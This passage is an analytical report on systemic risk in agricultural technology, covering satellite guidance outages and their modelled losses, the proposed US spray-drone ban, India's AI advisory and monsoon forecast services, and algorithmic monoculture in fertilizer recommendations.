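On 21 July, the FCC (2026) proposed to end the import and sale of older models too, if they have any one of seven features it considers "military-grade". These include a take-off weight of 55 pounds or more and the ability to dispense "economic poison", the term for pesticides in US aviation rules. Every drone that can spray pesticide would count as military-grade. The sales ban would begin 180 days after official publication, but farmers could keep flying the drones they own. Four days earlier, the FCC had separately proposed to end sales of approved products from a group of companies that included the Chinese spray-drone maker XAG. On 1 December 2026, *The "Military-Grade" Drone Ban* (Timm, 2026) still described the regulations as proposed.

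The FCC worries that someone could use spray drones for a chemical or biological attack on people or the food supply. It expects little economic harm, because military-grade drones are a minority of the market and American companies already make more of the expensive models. This may be true of drones in general, but the trade group's figure suggests it is badly wrong for farm sprayers. American makers of farm sprayers include Guardian Agriculture in Massachusetts and Hylio in Texas, which was raising money in 2025 for a factory that could build more than 5,000 drones a year. The FCC asked for comments on whether domestic alternatives exist, which suggests it was not sure.

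A ban on sales affects farmers much more slowly than an outage does. UC ANR, the University of California's farm advisory service, tells growers that they can keep using their drones and usually repair them with approved parts. It thinks the greatest risk is to future purchases and upgrades, especially for anyone who may need parts quickly during the season. The fleet would therefore shrink over several years as drones wore out, unless American factories could replace them fast enough. If only two or three American manufacturers succeeded, farmers would still depend on a few suppliers, though the government would trust those suppliers more.

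It may not always be clear who the supplier is. In July, the FCC began proceedings to revoke two approvals held by Odyssey Robot, a company it accuses of falsely claiming to make its drone in the United States.

### One telephone number

Most of the world's farmers have no guided tractor or spray drone, and they depend on software in quite different ways. India launched Bharat-VISTAAR, a national advisory service that uses AI, in Jaipur on 16 February 2026, according to the Indian Council of Agricultural Research (ICAR, 2026). Farmers call a single number to ask about crops, government schemes or market prices (The Free Press Journal, *Bharat VISTAAR agriculture AI tool launched in India*, 2026). The call needs no smartphone or internet connection.

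Bharat-VISTAAR's first phase offered Hindi and English, with a plan to expand to 11 languages. Agri Times' *AI revolution for farmers begins with Bharat-VISTAAR* says it also connects to regional services such as Maharashtra's MahaVistaar and AmulAI. The services could give different answers to the same question, but the national one bases its advice on ICAR's science, and the regional ones may well use the same recommendations. Indian farmers have long shared a source of official advice, but a model can now pass it on without a local adviser who might notice that it does not suit a particular village.

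India has about 110 million farmers who own land, according to *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture*, from NITI Aayog, the government's policy institute. Bharat-VISTAAR could reach that many. The number who call it regularly, and the number who then follow its recommendations, would be much better measures of concentration, but the launch announcements could not include those figures.

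A government might want one service for everyone because it costs far less than human advisers. The budget for 2026–27 was 150 crore rupees (1.5 billion), according to Firstpost, or about 14 rupees for each landowning farmer. In 2024 slides on an earlier pilot, Singh counted 550,000 human advisers for 260 million farmers, about one for every 470. The pilot's goal was to cut the cost of getting a farmer to adopt a practice from $35 to 35 cents.

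Public descriptions of Bharat-VISTAAR do not make clear which language model it uses. Singh's team tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as a way to rank the retrieved material by relevance. The share of answers containing invented information fell from 23% to zero in those tests, but the 2026 service may use a different model. Its callers speak many languages and dialects. Babu and Ramadugo (2026), in *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services*, found that accurate speech recognition and local vocabulary were key to building an AI voice adviser for Indian smallholders. If a service mishears the name of a pest, it could give the wrong advice even if it has good information about that pest.

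If a telephone advice line fails, a smallholder who plants and weeds by hand can keep working that day, while an American farmer with a 48-row planter may have to stop when its guidance system fails. But wrong advice could be harder for the smallholder to catch. The American farmer can compare a recommended rate with yield maps from earlier years or ask the dealer's agronomist. The smallholder may have only neighbours to ask, and they may have got their advice from the same line.

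## What happened when satellite guidance failed

Satellite guidance has failed over a wide area during sowing at least twice, in Australia and New Zealand in April 2023 and in the American Midwest in May 2024. Each was a common-cause failure, meaning that one fault disabled guidance on many farms at once because they shared a component. The outages lasted hours or days, and many farmers either waited or steered by hand. Nobody seems to have measured how much grain was lost because of the delays. The large dollar estimates for the American outage come from a model and depend heavily on its assumptions.

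### One satellite behind several brands

At 7.14 am Sydney time on Monday 17 April 2023, the communications satellite I-4 F1 stopped relaying signals over East Asia and the Pacific, according to iTnews' *Inmarsat working to recover from satellite outage*. Inmarsat, the British company that runs the satellite, later said it had lost part of its power and automatically suspended its services. The company ruled out an attack.

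GPS kept working, as RNT Foundation's *Farmers ‘crippled’ by satellite failure as GPS-guided tractors grind to a halt* (2023) points out, but farmers lost the correction signal. Firms that sell satellite corrections calculate them on the ground and send them through a communications satellite, because tractors may be far from a mobile mast. Several firms in this region used the same satellite. A list of affected services from Pivotel, an Australian communications company, includes both Trimble's RTX corrections and some of John Deere's (reproduced in DC Newsroom, 2023). SouthPAN, a free correction service run by the Australian and New Zealand governments, also went down. A farmer with a Trimble receiver and a neighbour with a Deere one could therefore lose guidance at the same moment, and nothing on either receiver would have warned them that this could happen.

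Reports disagree about how long the outage lasted. Inmarsat first suggested that recovery could take 10 to 12 hours (Forrester, 2023, *Inmarsat satellite suffers outage*), but it took much longer. *SouthPAN Outage Highlights Need for Redundancy Services* (Space and Defense, 2023) gives five days, which applies only to SouthPAN. That figure is slightly too long, since *SouthPAN services have been restored* (Spatial Source, 2023) puts the announcement of SouthPAN's return just after 10 am on the Friday, a little over four days after the failure.

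Commercial correction services came back sooner. In New Zealand, the Trimble-based service was working again on the morning of Wednesday 19 April, according to McAvinue in *Contractor wants refund after satellite failure*. Justin Everitt, a grower in New South Wales, said the outage set him back 48 hours. The best estimate is that farms using paid corrections lost service for about two days.

Everitt was sowing canola when the signal failed, and he stopped. He told The Daily Advertiser (*Farmer confidence shaken in tech after satellite outage*) that sowing without precise steering was impossible, and he had to find other jobs for employees he was paying to sow. Mark Dillon, a contractor in the far south of New Zealand, had five tractors affected, some of them sowing winter barley and wheat. He estimated that he lost up to 15% in efficiency, "maybe more", and doubted he would get any refund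 on his annual subscription of $2,500 a tractor.

Other farmers steered by hand. John Gladigau, who farms in South Australia, told Stock Journal's *Wake up call in GPS outage* that this is possible but "isn't that simple". A sprayer steered by hand might overlap its passes by 5 to 10%, which raises the cost of chemicals, fuel and labour by the same percentage, and any strips it misses can leave weeds or disease uncontrolled. A seeder without a precise position also can't follow a prescription map. Chris Groves, a grower with a 32-row planter, also worried about overlap in the Sydney Morning Herald report that Clarke (2023) reposted to a mailing list. He estimated that overlapping by two rows would cost him 4% more in fertilizer, at $1,300 a tonne, but two rows out of 32 is about 6%.

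The newspaper called farmers "crippled" in its headline, and Groves used the same word. Gladigau thought a couple of days without guidance had not been too problematic, though weeks would have been. In Queensland, the head of a farm lobby's grains section said the effect in his area was relatively minimal because winter sowing had barely started. These accounts are compatible, because the main sowing season was still to come in much of the country, while farmers such as Groves had just had the first good rain of autumn and wanted to use it. No public total exists for the region's losses, but it may well have been small, since so many farms could catch up.

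### A storm in the upper atmosphere

On Friday 10 May 2024, satellite signals were arriving distorted, although the signals and their corrections were being transmitted normally. Several eruptions on the Sun had thrown magnetized material towards Earth, causing the strongest geomagnetic storm in about 20 years. Scientists named it the Gannon storm after Jennifer Gannon, a space-weather researcher who had recently died.

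Free electrons in the ionosphere, the charged layer of the upper atmosphere, delay satellite signals. On a calm day the layer is fairly even, so corrections remove most of the error.

During the storm, energetic particles entered the atmosphere along the aurora and knocked more electrons loose. Griffin and colleagues describe how the electron content of the ionosphere over the American Corn Belt rose from less than 10 units to more than 60. At the main GPS frequency, each unit adds about 16 centimetres to the apparent distance of a satellite overhead, so 50 extra units add about 8 metres.

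The layer of extra electrons was patchy, which made it harder to correct for than an even one. A base station measures the delay along its own line to the satellite, so its correction is wrong if the tractor's signal passes through a denser patch a few miles away. The patches also make the signal flicker (scintillation). To reach centimetre accuracy, a receiver tracks individual waves of the signal, each about 19 centimetres long. When the signal flickers, the receiver can lose count of the waves and have to start again. If this keeps happening, it can't give a precise position.

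Younas, Nishimura and colleagues (2025), in *Spatio-Temporal Evolution of Mid-Latitude GPS Scintillation and Position Errors*, measured the position errors with a network of fixed GPS receivers that geologists use to track movement of the Earth's crust. The receivers are anchored to the ground, so any sudden movement in their data was an error. Errors reached 70 metres in the central United States and were 10 to 20 metres in the south-west. The disturbance lasted up to two days and was worst for about six hours, according to *May 2024 solar storm cost $500 million in damages to farmers* (2025), a Space.com article based partly on interviews with the researchers.

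Farmers' own reports fit these measurements. The first came from North Dakota at about three in the afternoon, and others followed from further south. Farmers typically described about four hours of trouble that day. Some said their tractors had veered 10 to 20 metres off course, according to UCAR's *Space weather impacts on GPS extend to polar regions*. In Nebraska, Kevin Kenney told 404 Media's *Solar Storm Knocks Out Farmers' Tractor GPS Systems During Peak Planting Season* that "all the tractors are sitting at the ends of the field". Michelle O'Connor, who grows maize in Minnesota, said her John Deere has no switch for planting manually. Many farmers assumed at first that their own machine had a fault. Forecasters had warned airlines and power companies about the storm but did not know it would matter to farms, according to MPR News' *Gannon solar storm cost corn growers a billion dollars*.

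Many farms lost nothing. Farmers still using mechanical row markers could plant as usual, and some with satellite guidance kept planting and accepted crooked rows. Many fields in the eastern Corn Belt were too wet to plant anyway. AgWeb's *Solar Storms Knocked Connected Machines Offline* (2024) quotes an agricultural lender who had heard of scattered delays but "no major disruptions", and suggests that social media made the outage look worse than it was.

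It is still unclear which equipment failed. Griffin and colleagues, relying on a farming podcast, thought that free WAAS corrections and radio from a single base station did worst, and that networks of base stations did better. Cozzens's *Analysis of geomagnetic storm shows need for mitigation during ionospheric disruptions* describes the opposite expectation in the receiver study, that networks probably had errors for longer because the disturbances were so local. John Deere's *Older GPS Receivers Disrupted by Solar Storm* attributes the failures to the age of the receiver, and says the company's newest model held up because it tracks about 40 satellites and discards the disturbed signals. That is plausible, but the company sells the replacement. Without knowing which systems failed, or how many farms use each, nobody can count the farms that had to stop.

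### How the loss estimate works

Griffin and colleagues dealt with this by building a model and publishing its assumptions so that readers could substitute their own. The calculation for Illinois follows.

1. *Acres not planted.* The farm is assumed to plant nothing for four hours. A 12-row planter covering 15.9 acres an hour would have planted 63.6 acres in that time, and a 16-row planter 84.8.
2. *Yield lost on each acre.* A delay of one, two or three weeks costs 4%, 14% or 24% of the potential yield. Illinois averages 203 bushels an acre, so a three-week delay costs 48.7 bushels.
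3. *Loss per farm.* Multiplying the two gives 3,099 bushels for the smaller planter and 4,132 for the larger. At $4 a bushel, the farm loses $12,394 or $16,526.
4. *Farms affected.* Illinois has 71,123 farms, of which about 34%, or 24,054, use satellite guidance. The model treats between a quarter and three-quarters of these as vulnerable, which gives 6,014 to 18,040 farms.
5. *Totals.* Multiplying the loss per farm by the number of farms gives the state's loss. The same calculation for 11 other Midwestern states gives the regional one.

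A four-hour outage can delay planting on the last field of the season by three weeks. Castillo (2024), in *This spring's solar storm could cost American farms $500 million*, calls this last land the "marginal acre". The farmer may plant the missed field the next morning, but that pushes back the field planned for that morning, and so on until the last field is planted four hours late. If rain arrives first, those hours can become days or weeks. The familiar estimate of a $12,000 to $17,000 loss for an Illinois farm is based on a three-week delay to the last acres. If the delay is one week, the loss is $2,066 to $2,754.

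The regional totals vary even more. These are the modelled losses across the 12 states, in millions of dollars:

| Delay | A quarter of guided farms, 12-row planter | A quarter, 16-row | Three-quarters, 12-row | Three-quarters, 16-row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 70 | 94 | 212 | 282 |
| Two weeks | 247 | 329 | 742 | 988 |
| Three weeks | 424 | 565 | 1,272 | 1,695 |

Measured in grain, the estimates range from 17.4 million to 424 million bushels, a difference of about 24 times. Most of that difference comes from the length of the delay, which changes the result sixfold, and the share of farms affected, which changes it threefold. Griffin and colleagues had no data on that share because the market shares of the different correction systems are unknown, so they chose 25% and 75%.

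The loss is between 0.2 and 4.7 bushels an acre when spread over the 90.6 million acres of maize that American farmers planted in 2024. Griffin and colleagues describe it as "a negligible one to two bushel per planted acre". That is right if a quarter of the guided farms were delayed by three weeks, but well below their own highest estimate. Even 4.7 bushels is less than 3% of a normal American yield, so the storm was unlikely to noticeably reduce the national harvest.

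The upper case is also hard to reconcile with the planting records. It estimates that vulnerable farms in Illinois failed to plant 1.5 million acres in four hours. Over that whole week, planting in the state rose from 32% to 42% of 10.8 million acres, or only about 1.1 million acres. Rain had limited fieldwork, but it's difficult to believe that one afternoon would have more than doubled the week's total. The lower case, at about 380,000 acres, is much easier to accept.

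A three-week delay everywhere also seems unlikely. Half of the 12 states were at or ahead of their usual progress on 12 May, and by 26 May planting across the region had caught up with its long-term average. The left half of the table, from $70 million to $565 million, therefore looks more realistic than the right. The true figure could be even lower, because the model treats every affected farm as having stopped completely, and some did not.

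It also leaves out cotton, peanuts, soybeans and sugar beet, as well as the cost of the data that machines failed to record. Farmers use that data to compare seed varieties and plan the following year, and a gap in one season's data can spoil a multi-season experiment.

### Why three different totals circulate

The first estimate of losses was $500 million. Within six weeks of the storm, Castillo attributed it to Terry Griffin, the Kansas State University economist who later led the detailed study. Castillo also reported that affected farms lost about $1 an acre. At that rate, losses on every acre of American maize would come to only $91 million. A loss of $500 million would require 500 million acres, about twice the area that American farmers planted with all their main field crops that year. The total and the rate can't both be right, yet ScienceAlert (2026) was still repeating the total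 two years later.

The more exact-looking $565 million is from one cell of the table, the case with a three-week delay, 16-row planters and a quarter of guided farms affected. *Could last year’s Gannon space storm and GNSS outage impact farmers again?*, a university press release (Klaudt, 2025), called it "an assumed $565 million in losses". The word "assumed" is important but easy to drop when quoting the number.

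MPR News gave a higher figure in June 2026, "more than a billion dollars", but did not explain which case it meant. Only two of the twelve cases exceed a billion dollars, and both assume a three-week delay on three-quarters of guided farms. The reporters may instead have rounded up the $988 million in a poster version of the study (Griffin, *SpaceWx Economics*). The poster's table shows only the highest assumptions for planters and affected farms.

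The figure of $17,000 per farm has changed meaning in a similar way. MPR News reports it as the average loss on affected farms, and Oklahoma Farm Report's *The Space Plowboy Helping Make GPS More and More Valuable* quotes Griffin saying the same and adding that it was "not catastrophic". In the study, it is the worst case for Illinois, the state with the highest yields. Dividing the highest regional total by the number of affected farms gives an average of about $14,300, and the average is lower in every other case.

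All these figures are modelled losses. Measuring the actual loss would require knowing which counties lost guidance and for how long, then comparing harvests on farms that stopped with harvests on similar farms that did not. Griffin and colleagues say the outage's exact extent was still unknown when they wrote.

They argue more broadly that outages now cost more than they used to. In 2010 Griffin estimated that losing satellite guidance for a whole season would cost Midwestern farms $500 million, about as much as losing it for four hours costs in some of the later study's cases. He calculated this by subtracting the income that guidance added to a farm. Many of today's planters, such as O'Connor's, are built around guidance, so a farm that loses it can't simply go back to its old way of working. But part of the increase comes from the method, since the older estimate was based on farms carrying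 on less efficiently and the newer one is based on them stopping.

The storm came at a bad time for farmers. Since 2000, only six days during peak maize planting have had comparably severe disturbance. Four were in 2005, when farmers used guidance on less than 20% of planted acres, and the other two were in May 2024. Another storm in October 2024 caused smaller errors and came at harvest, when combines could keep cutting even if their yield maps were unreliable. A severe storm in November 2025 pushed errors past 10 metres in parts of the country. Researchers quoted in RNT Foundation's *November 2025 geomagnetic superstorm 30 ft GPS errors* (2026) warned that it could have cost farmers hundreds of millions of dollars had it struck in spring. Storms this strong tend to come in the few years around the peak of the Sun's 11-year cycle, so the risk should fall for a while and return in the 2030s.

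### Farming under jamming in Ukraine

Gladigau worried about an outage lasting weeks. Ukrainian farmers have faced something closer to this, because the war has made interference with satellite signals routine. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a transmitter on the same frequency can drown them out over a wide area. Armies jam them to stop drones and guided weapons. Tractors within range lose their position too, and a better correction signal doesn't help because the receiver can't pick up the satellite signals it needs to correct.

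In a 2026 survey by Aggeek, a Ukrainian agricultural technology group, 89% of respondents agreed that electronic warfare and GPS disruption were the main obstacle to developing precision farming. The results appear in *Українські аграрії називають РЕБ головним викликом точного землеробства* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение. Respondents reported navigation failures and less accurate fieldwork. Equipment costs and a shortage of skills were once the main barriers, but respondents now care more about whether the technology can withstand interference.

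The farms still practise precision agriculture but switch to backup methods when the signal fails. Demand has grown for equipment that tolerates an unstable signal or quickly recovers a lost position. Farms also increasingly value other sources of navigation and software that can compensate for a lost signal. The article does not report how many farms use each of these, how well they work or what they cost.

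The sample is also hard to judge, because the article describes it only as farms that work almost 7% of the country's agricultural land. Ukraine's largest agricultural companies each farm hundreds of thousands of hectares, so the sample could be a few dozen farms or several thousand. Farms that had abandoned the technology, or never adopted it, may have been less likely to answer a survey about digital agriculture. The 89% is therefore good evidence that jamming is a serious nuisance for farms that use satellite guidance, but it doesn't measure how much food they failed to grow. Harvest records would not easily show this either, because Ukrainian farms have also lost land, workers and export routes to the war.

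## When many farms follow the same advice

A farmer usually notices within minutes when satellite guidance fails, because the tractor stops or leaves its row. Bad advice can go unnoticed for a whole season, because the weather could just as easily explain a poor harvest.

Such mistakes threaten the food supply mainly when many farms err in the same direction. Theory can show when shared mistakes matter, and most of the useful field evidence comes from monsoon forecasts that India's government has sent to tens of millions of farmers since 2025.

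### A model of shared mistakes

*Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (Belgaid, 2026) models what happens when many farms take fertilizer advice from the same few programs. It splits each program's error into a common part and a farm-specific part. The common error is the same on every farm that uses the program. For example, a program trained on data from a run of dry years might set nitrogen too low everywhere. The farm-specific error is whatever remains, such as the effect of one bad soil sample.

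Four quantities go into the calculation:

- *Risk* (r) is the average squared error of a program's advice, so a mistake twice as large counts four times as much.
- *Common share* (ρ) is the fraction of that risk that comes from the common error.
- *Adoption share* (q) is the fraction of farms that use the program.
- *Penalty weight* (λ) sets how much an error in the total matters compared with errors on individual farms.

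Society's loss has a private part and a collective part. The private part is half the average risk, since farmers pay for mistakes on their own land. The collective part is a penalty on the error that remains after averaging over all the farms, and it could represent nitrate in a shared river or a shortfall in the national harvest. Farm-specific errors almost disappear from that average when there are 10,000 farms, because the highs and lows cancel. A common error does not shrink at all if everyone uses the same program. With many farms, the total is close to:

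loss = ½ × Σ q r + ½ × λ × ρ × Σ q² r

Σ means the sum over all programs. If the programs are equally accurate, the collective part is proportional to the sum of their squared shares. That sum is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to measure market concentration. It equals 1 when every farm uses the same program and 0.25 when four programs each have a quarter of the farms, so splitting the farms equally among four programs instead of one would remove three-quarters of the collective loss.

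Usually one program is better than the others, so moving a farm off it raises that farm's risk. Belgaid shows that moving the first few farms from the best program (risk r₁) to the second best (risk r₂) still reduces the total loss if λ is greater than (r₂ − r₁) / (2ρr₁).

Suppose the two programs' risks are 0.10 and 0.12, a quarter of the risk is common, and λ is 20, far above the threshold of 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4. If every farm uses the better program, the private loss is 0.05 and the collective loss is ½ × 20 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.25, for a total of 0.30. The total is lowest, at about 0.19, when about 44.5% of farms use the worse program. The private loss then rises to 0.054, but the collective loss falls to 0.136.

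This gain depends on the two programs having unrelated common errors. Programs that learned from the same soil maps and field trials would tend to be wrong together, and replacing one with the other would change little. Adding a correlation between the common errors to the same example gives these results:

| Correlation between common errors | Best share for the worse program | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
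| 0 | 44.5% | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 23% | 0.29 |
| 0.9 or more | 0% | 0.30 |

Once the correlation passes about 0.9, the best policy is to give everyone the better program again.

It is also unclear who would agree to use the worse program. In the example, its users face 20% more risk than their neighbours, so no farmer would choose it for the good of the country. A national advisory service could assign programs without asking farmers. Belgaid limits how far the average risk may rise, but that limit does not protect the farmers assigned the worse program.

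### What the Moroccan figures show

Belgaid applied the model to five Moroccan cereal systems: rainfed barley, maize for grain, maize for silage, irrigated wheat and rainfed wheat. The data came from tests of nine families of machine-learning models that predict how much nitrogen, phosphate and potash to apply at a given location. Belgaid looked for the best mix of the three most accurate models for each crop, allowing the average risk to rise by up to 10%. The modelled loss fell in all five systems, from 10.89% for irrigated wheat to 41.53% for silage maize. The best mix for irrigated wheat still kept nearly 92% of farms on one model.

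These percentages depend on parameters that were assumed rather than measured. Belgaid chose a common share of 0.25, a penalty weight of 20 and no correlation between the models' common errors, and says the true values cannot be determined from the test results. When the correlation was set to 0.5, the gains fell to between about 1% and 16%, and at 0.95 they almost disappeared.

A high correlation is likely here because all nine model families learned to imitate a single source, the Moroccan recommendation service Fertimap. In these tests, risk means disagreement with Fertimap, and nobody checked the advice against a crop. For barley, the best model reproduced about 99.995% of the variation in Fertimap's recommendations. If Fertimap recommends too little phosphate for some region, all nine will do the same, and combining them can't correct the error.

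*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) treats this as a separate kind of systemic risk, in which several models fail together because they learned from similar data. Counting suppliers would not reveal this risk, because a market in which nine companies each sold one of the nine Moroccan models would look healthy.

### Crop monoculture and algorithmic monoculture

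Belgaid's paper is part of a wider argument about algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan made the original case against it in 2021, which Hedden and Raghavan summarise in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). In their model, two firms each hire one person, and each firm can rank the candidates with its own algorithm or with a more accurate one that both can use. The firms choose in random order, and the second picks from whoever is left. In some cases each firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two people hired are better on average if both firms use their own, because two independent rankings contain more information than one ranking used twice.

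The useful lesson for farming is that each farmer can have good reason to pick the best program and the overall result can still be worse. The mechanism does not carry over, because two farmers with the same nitrogen advice are not competing for one candidate. Their decisions combine to affect rivers, prices and the total harvest, which is why Belgaid needed a different model.

Raghavan now thinks the danger is smaller than critics suppose. He and Hedden accept that planting a single crop species increases the risk of total crop failure, but they say a quick analogy with farming shows little about algorithms. They are right that the analogy needs a mechanism, because a fungus spreads from one field to the next, while a bad nitrogen rate stays on the farms that use the program.

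However, some of Hedden and Raghavan's reassurance applies only to hiring. Critics fear that a shared algorithm would shut the same people out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan answer that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be out of work whichever algorithms the firms use. The total harvest isn't fixed, so it falls if every farm applies too little nitrogen.

They take the loss of information more seriously. A group of different algorithms provides more information than any one of them, if each is as good as the shared one, and it also leads to more options being tried. On farms, some fields would get more nitrogen than the standard recommendation and others less. If every farm in a county applied exactly the recommended rate, nobody would find out how a different rate would have performed.

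Their suggested remedy is an ensemble, a single program that combines the outputs of many. Belgaid's analysis leaves this option out. In the worked example, every farm would apply a weighted average of the two programs' rates. If all the errors are independent, the best weighting reduces the total loss to 0.16, from 0.19 when the farms are divided between the programs, and no farm has to use the worse program alone. Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether ensembles are practical, and rival vendors might well refuse to combine their products. An ensemble also puts every farm back on one service, so it reduces shared errors but not the risk of a shared outage.

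### India's monsoon forecasts

India's agriculture ministry used an ensemble to forecast the start of the 2025 monsoon. In May and June it texted about 38 million farmers in 13 states the chances that the monsoon would start in their area in the coming weeks.

Farmers without irrigation want to sow when continuous rain begins. If they sow after an early burst and a dry spell follows, the seedlings can die. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the monsoon's onset as the first five-day wet spell that is at least as heavy as usual for the place and is not followed by a ten-day dry spell in the next 30 days.

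*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI weather models and one conventional model on past monsoons to choose which ones to use. For forecasts up to 15 days ahead in the main monsoon region, most models predicted the date about two days more accurately than the historical average did. For longer forecasts, most were no better than the average. No model was consistently the best.

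All six AI models learned how the atmosphere behaves from ERA5, a European reconstruction of past weather, and five learned rainfall from it too. ERA5 shows too little rain in north-west India and too much in the south-east. The sixth model, Google's NeuralGCM, learned rainfall from satellite data, which has a similar but weaker bias. The models that gave probabilities were also overconfident. A forecaster who switched from one developer's model to another's might therefore keep some of the same errors. These similarities only suggest that the models' errors are correlated. Measuring the correlation would require checking how often the models missed the onset in the same place and year.

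Aitken and colleagues combined NeuralGCM and AIFS, a model from the European forecasting centre, with 124 years of Indian rain-gauge records. The records let them account for whether the rain has already come, which every farmer knows. In an area at about 18° north, historical dates alone give a 9% chance that the monsoon will start in the week after 26 June. If it has not started by 26 June, the chance is 42%. At longer ranges this simple calculation beat NeuralGCM on some measures, so farmers who relied on the AI forecast alone could have been worse informed than before.

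The combined forecast did better than any of its parts. Aitken and colleagues judged it mainly by the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened. For forecasts one week ahead in 2000–2024, its score was about 15% better than the gauge calculation's. The advantage shrank at longer ranges but lasted to four weeks. Most of those years overlap with the AI models' training data, which could make the forecast look better than it is. However, it also beat the gauge calculation in 1965–1978, before that data begins.

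In 2025 the monsoon reached the Indian mainland on 24 May, eight days early, and then stalled for more than two weeks. The forecast predicted the pause. Its Brier score was about 20% better than the score from using historical dates, partly because the historical dates were unusually inaccurate that year. The forecast was about as accurate as in a normal season.

Getting the messages out on time was harder. The forecasts covered 28 squares of land, each more than 200 kilometres across. In seven of them the monsoon had started before the first message went out, and five more got a message one to three days after the start. Aitken and colleagues leave these messages out of their accuracy figures because the model was not at fault. The same monsoon crosses all 28 squares, so they are not separate tests, and a single season gives little idea of how often the forecast will be wrong for most of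 the country at once.

The messages gave probabilities, not instructions, because the forecasters do not know each farmer's circumstances. Someone with no savings may decide not to sow if there is a 30% chance of a false start, while a neighbour with a job in town may take the risk. Giving probabilities also provides some protection against a shared mistake, because farmers who receive the same wrong forecast will not all do the same thing.

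That protection is weaker if farmers read a probability as an instruction. PxD, which helps governments run digital advice services, tested the wording and found that farmers liked phrases such as "high chance" next to the numbers, according to its *2025 Annual Impact Report* (2026). One farmer remembered a message saying that continuous rain would come before 24 June, "with high chances", and told PxD, "We farmed according to it."

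### How farmers respond to a forecast

The strongest evidence comes from an earlier trial in the state of Telangana. In *The value of forecasts*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues randomly assigned 250 villages to receive a monsoon forecast, an offer of insurance, or neither. The Potsdam Institute in Germany issued the forecast about 40 days before the expected rain.

The forecast predicted an average monsoon, which was bad news for farmers who had expected an early one. They cultivated 22% less land than similar farmers in the comparison villages, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, a summary from a research network that specialises in such trials. Farmers who had expected a late monsoon cultivated 21% more. Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025) reports that they also spent 34% more on their crops before harvest. The forecast was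 very accurate, and food consumption per person rose by 7% in the villages that received it. Its effect on profits is less clear because severe floods hit the area.

The evidence from the 2025 programme is weaker. Asia Insurance Post's *AI-based monsoon forecasting scheme implemented* (2025) gives the widely quoted figure that 31–52% of farmers changed their planting decisions, mostly about when to prepare the land and sow. This figure comes from phone surveys by government call centres in two states, and farmers may have told the government what it wanted to hear. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a randomised comparison in a third state, Odisha. Both groups received the forecast by text and one also received voice calls, so the comparison can show whether the calls helped, but not what farmers would have done without a forecast.

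### What a shared miss would do

In Telangana, some farmers expected the monsoon up to four weeks earlier than others, but their average guess was close to the true date. In Belgaid's terms, they had large farm-specific errors and a small common error. A forecast brings their guesses closer together and moves the average towards the forecast date, which helps when the forecast is right. But tests on the past 50 years suggest that the Potsdam forecast is right about 73% of the time, so in roughly one year in four it would move everyone's guesses towards the wrong date.

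The size of that push depends on how much farmers trust the forecast. In the trial, their beliefs were 27% closer to the forecast date than those of farmers in the comparison villages. If farmers moved 27% of the way towards a forecast that was two weeks wrong, the average guess would be off by about four days. But trust could grow after a few accurate forecasts, and a wrong one would then do more damage.

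The effect on planting could be much larger. In the trial year, some farmers cut back while others expanded, which would have limited the change in total area. But a forecast that wrongly predicted a very late monsoon would be bad news for almost everyone, and the farmers who received it might all cut their cultivated area by 22%. This estimate is extrapolated from 100 villages and is probably too high, because some farmers could plant more once the rain came. In 2024, the trial's forecast went to 850,000 farmers in Telangana, according to PxD's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*.

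The 2025 messages carried less of this risk because the forecasters updated them every week. A farmer who received a wrong forecast in May could get a better one in June, though perhaps after buying seed or renting land. Some decisions are even easier to change. The Innovation Commission notes that farmers in Pakistan who received forecasts were less likely to irrigate or apply pesticide when heavy rain was due. If the rain did not come, most of them could do the work a few days later.

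Advice can also prevent losses. PxD reports that during bad weather in Odisha, farmers who received its digital advice harvested up to 9% more than other farmers and had 21% fewer cases of severe crop loss. PxD provides the service, so it has an interest in reporting good results. If farmers saw gains of that size in most bad seasons, the gains could outweigh the losses from an occasional shared mistake.

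India's official forecast of the monsoon's arrival was wrong in 2026, though this probably misled few farmers. On 15 May the India Meteorological Department predicted that the monsoon would reach Kerala, at India's southern tip, by 26 May (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026, *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*). It arrived about five days after the end of the forecast's four-day margin of error (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Monsoon*). In June it stalled, leaving rainfall 38% below normal nationally and 62% below normal in central India (Sangomla, 2026, *India’s monsoon has hit a pause*). But the Kerala date is a poor guide to when rain will reach other states. According to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, farmers often hear that the monsoon has reached Kerala and then wait for it to reach them.

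The department's new local forecasts would be a better test. Since May 2026 it has used AI to predict the monsoon's progress each week, up to four weeks ahead, in 3,196 blocks, which are small administrative areas (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). Comparing these forecasts with that summer's rain-gauge records would show whether the forecasts for large groups of blocks were wrong in the same direction. More farmers are likely to depend on such forecasts soon, since PxD planned to help send them to over 50 million people in India and Ethiopia in 2026.

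### Prices when everyone plants the same crop

Correct advice can also cause losses if too many people follow it. Farmers in the Telangana trial who got good news about the monsoon were 36% more likely to grow a cash crop. If millions of farmers made the same switch, instead of a few hundred households, they could push down the price of cotton.

People do not eat much more when food gets cheaper, so a small surplus can lower the price a lot. Suppose the price falls by 2% for every 1% increase in the harvest. If nearly all farmers follow a recommendation that raises their output by 10%, the price falls by about 20%, and they earn 12% less (1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88). The few who ignore it earn 20% less. Researchers comparing the two groups would find that the advice worked, although its widespread use had left every farmer worse off. People who buy food would gain from the lower price.

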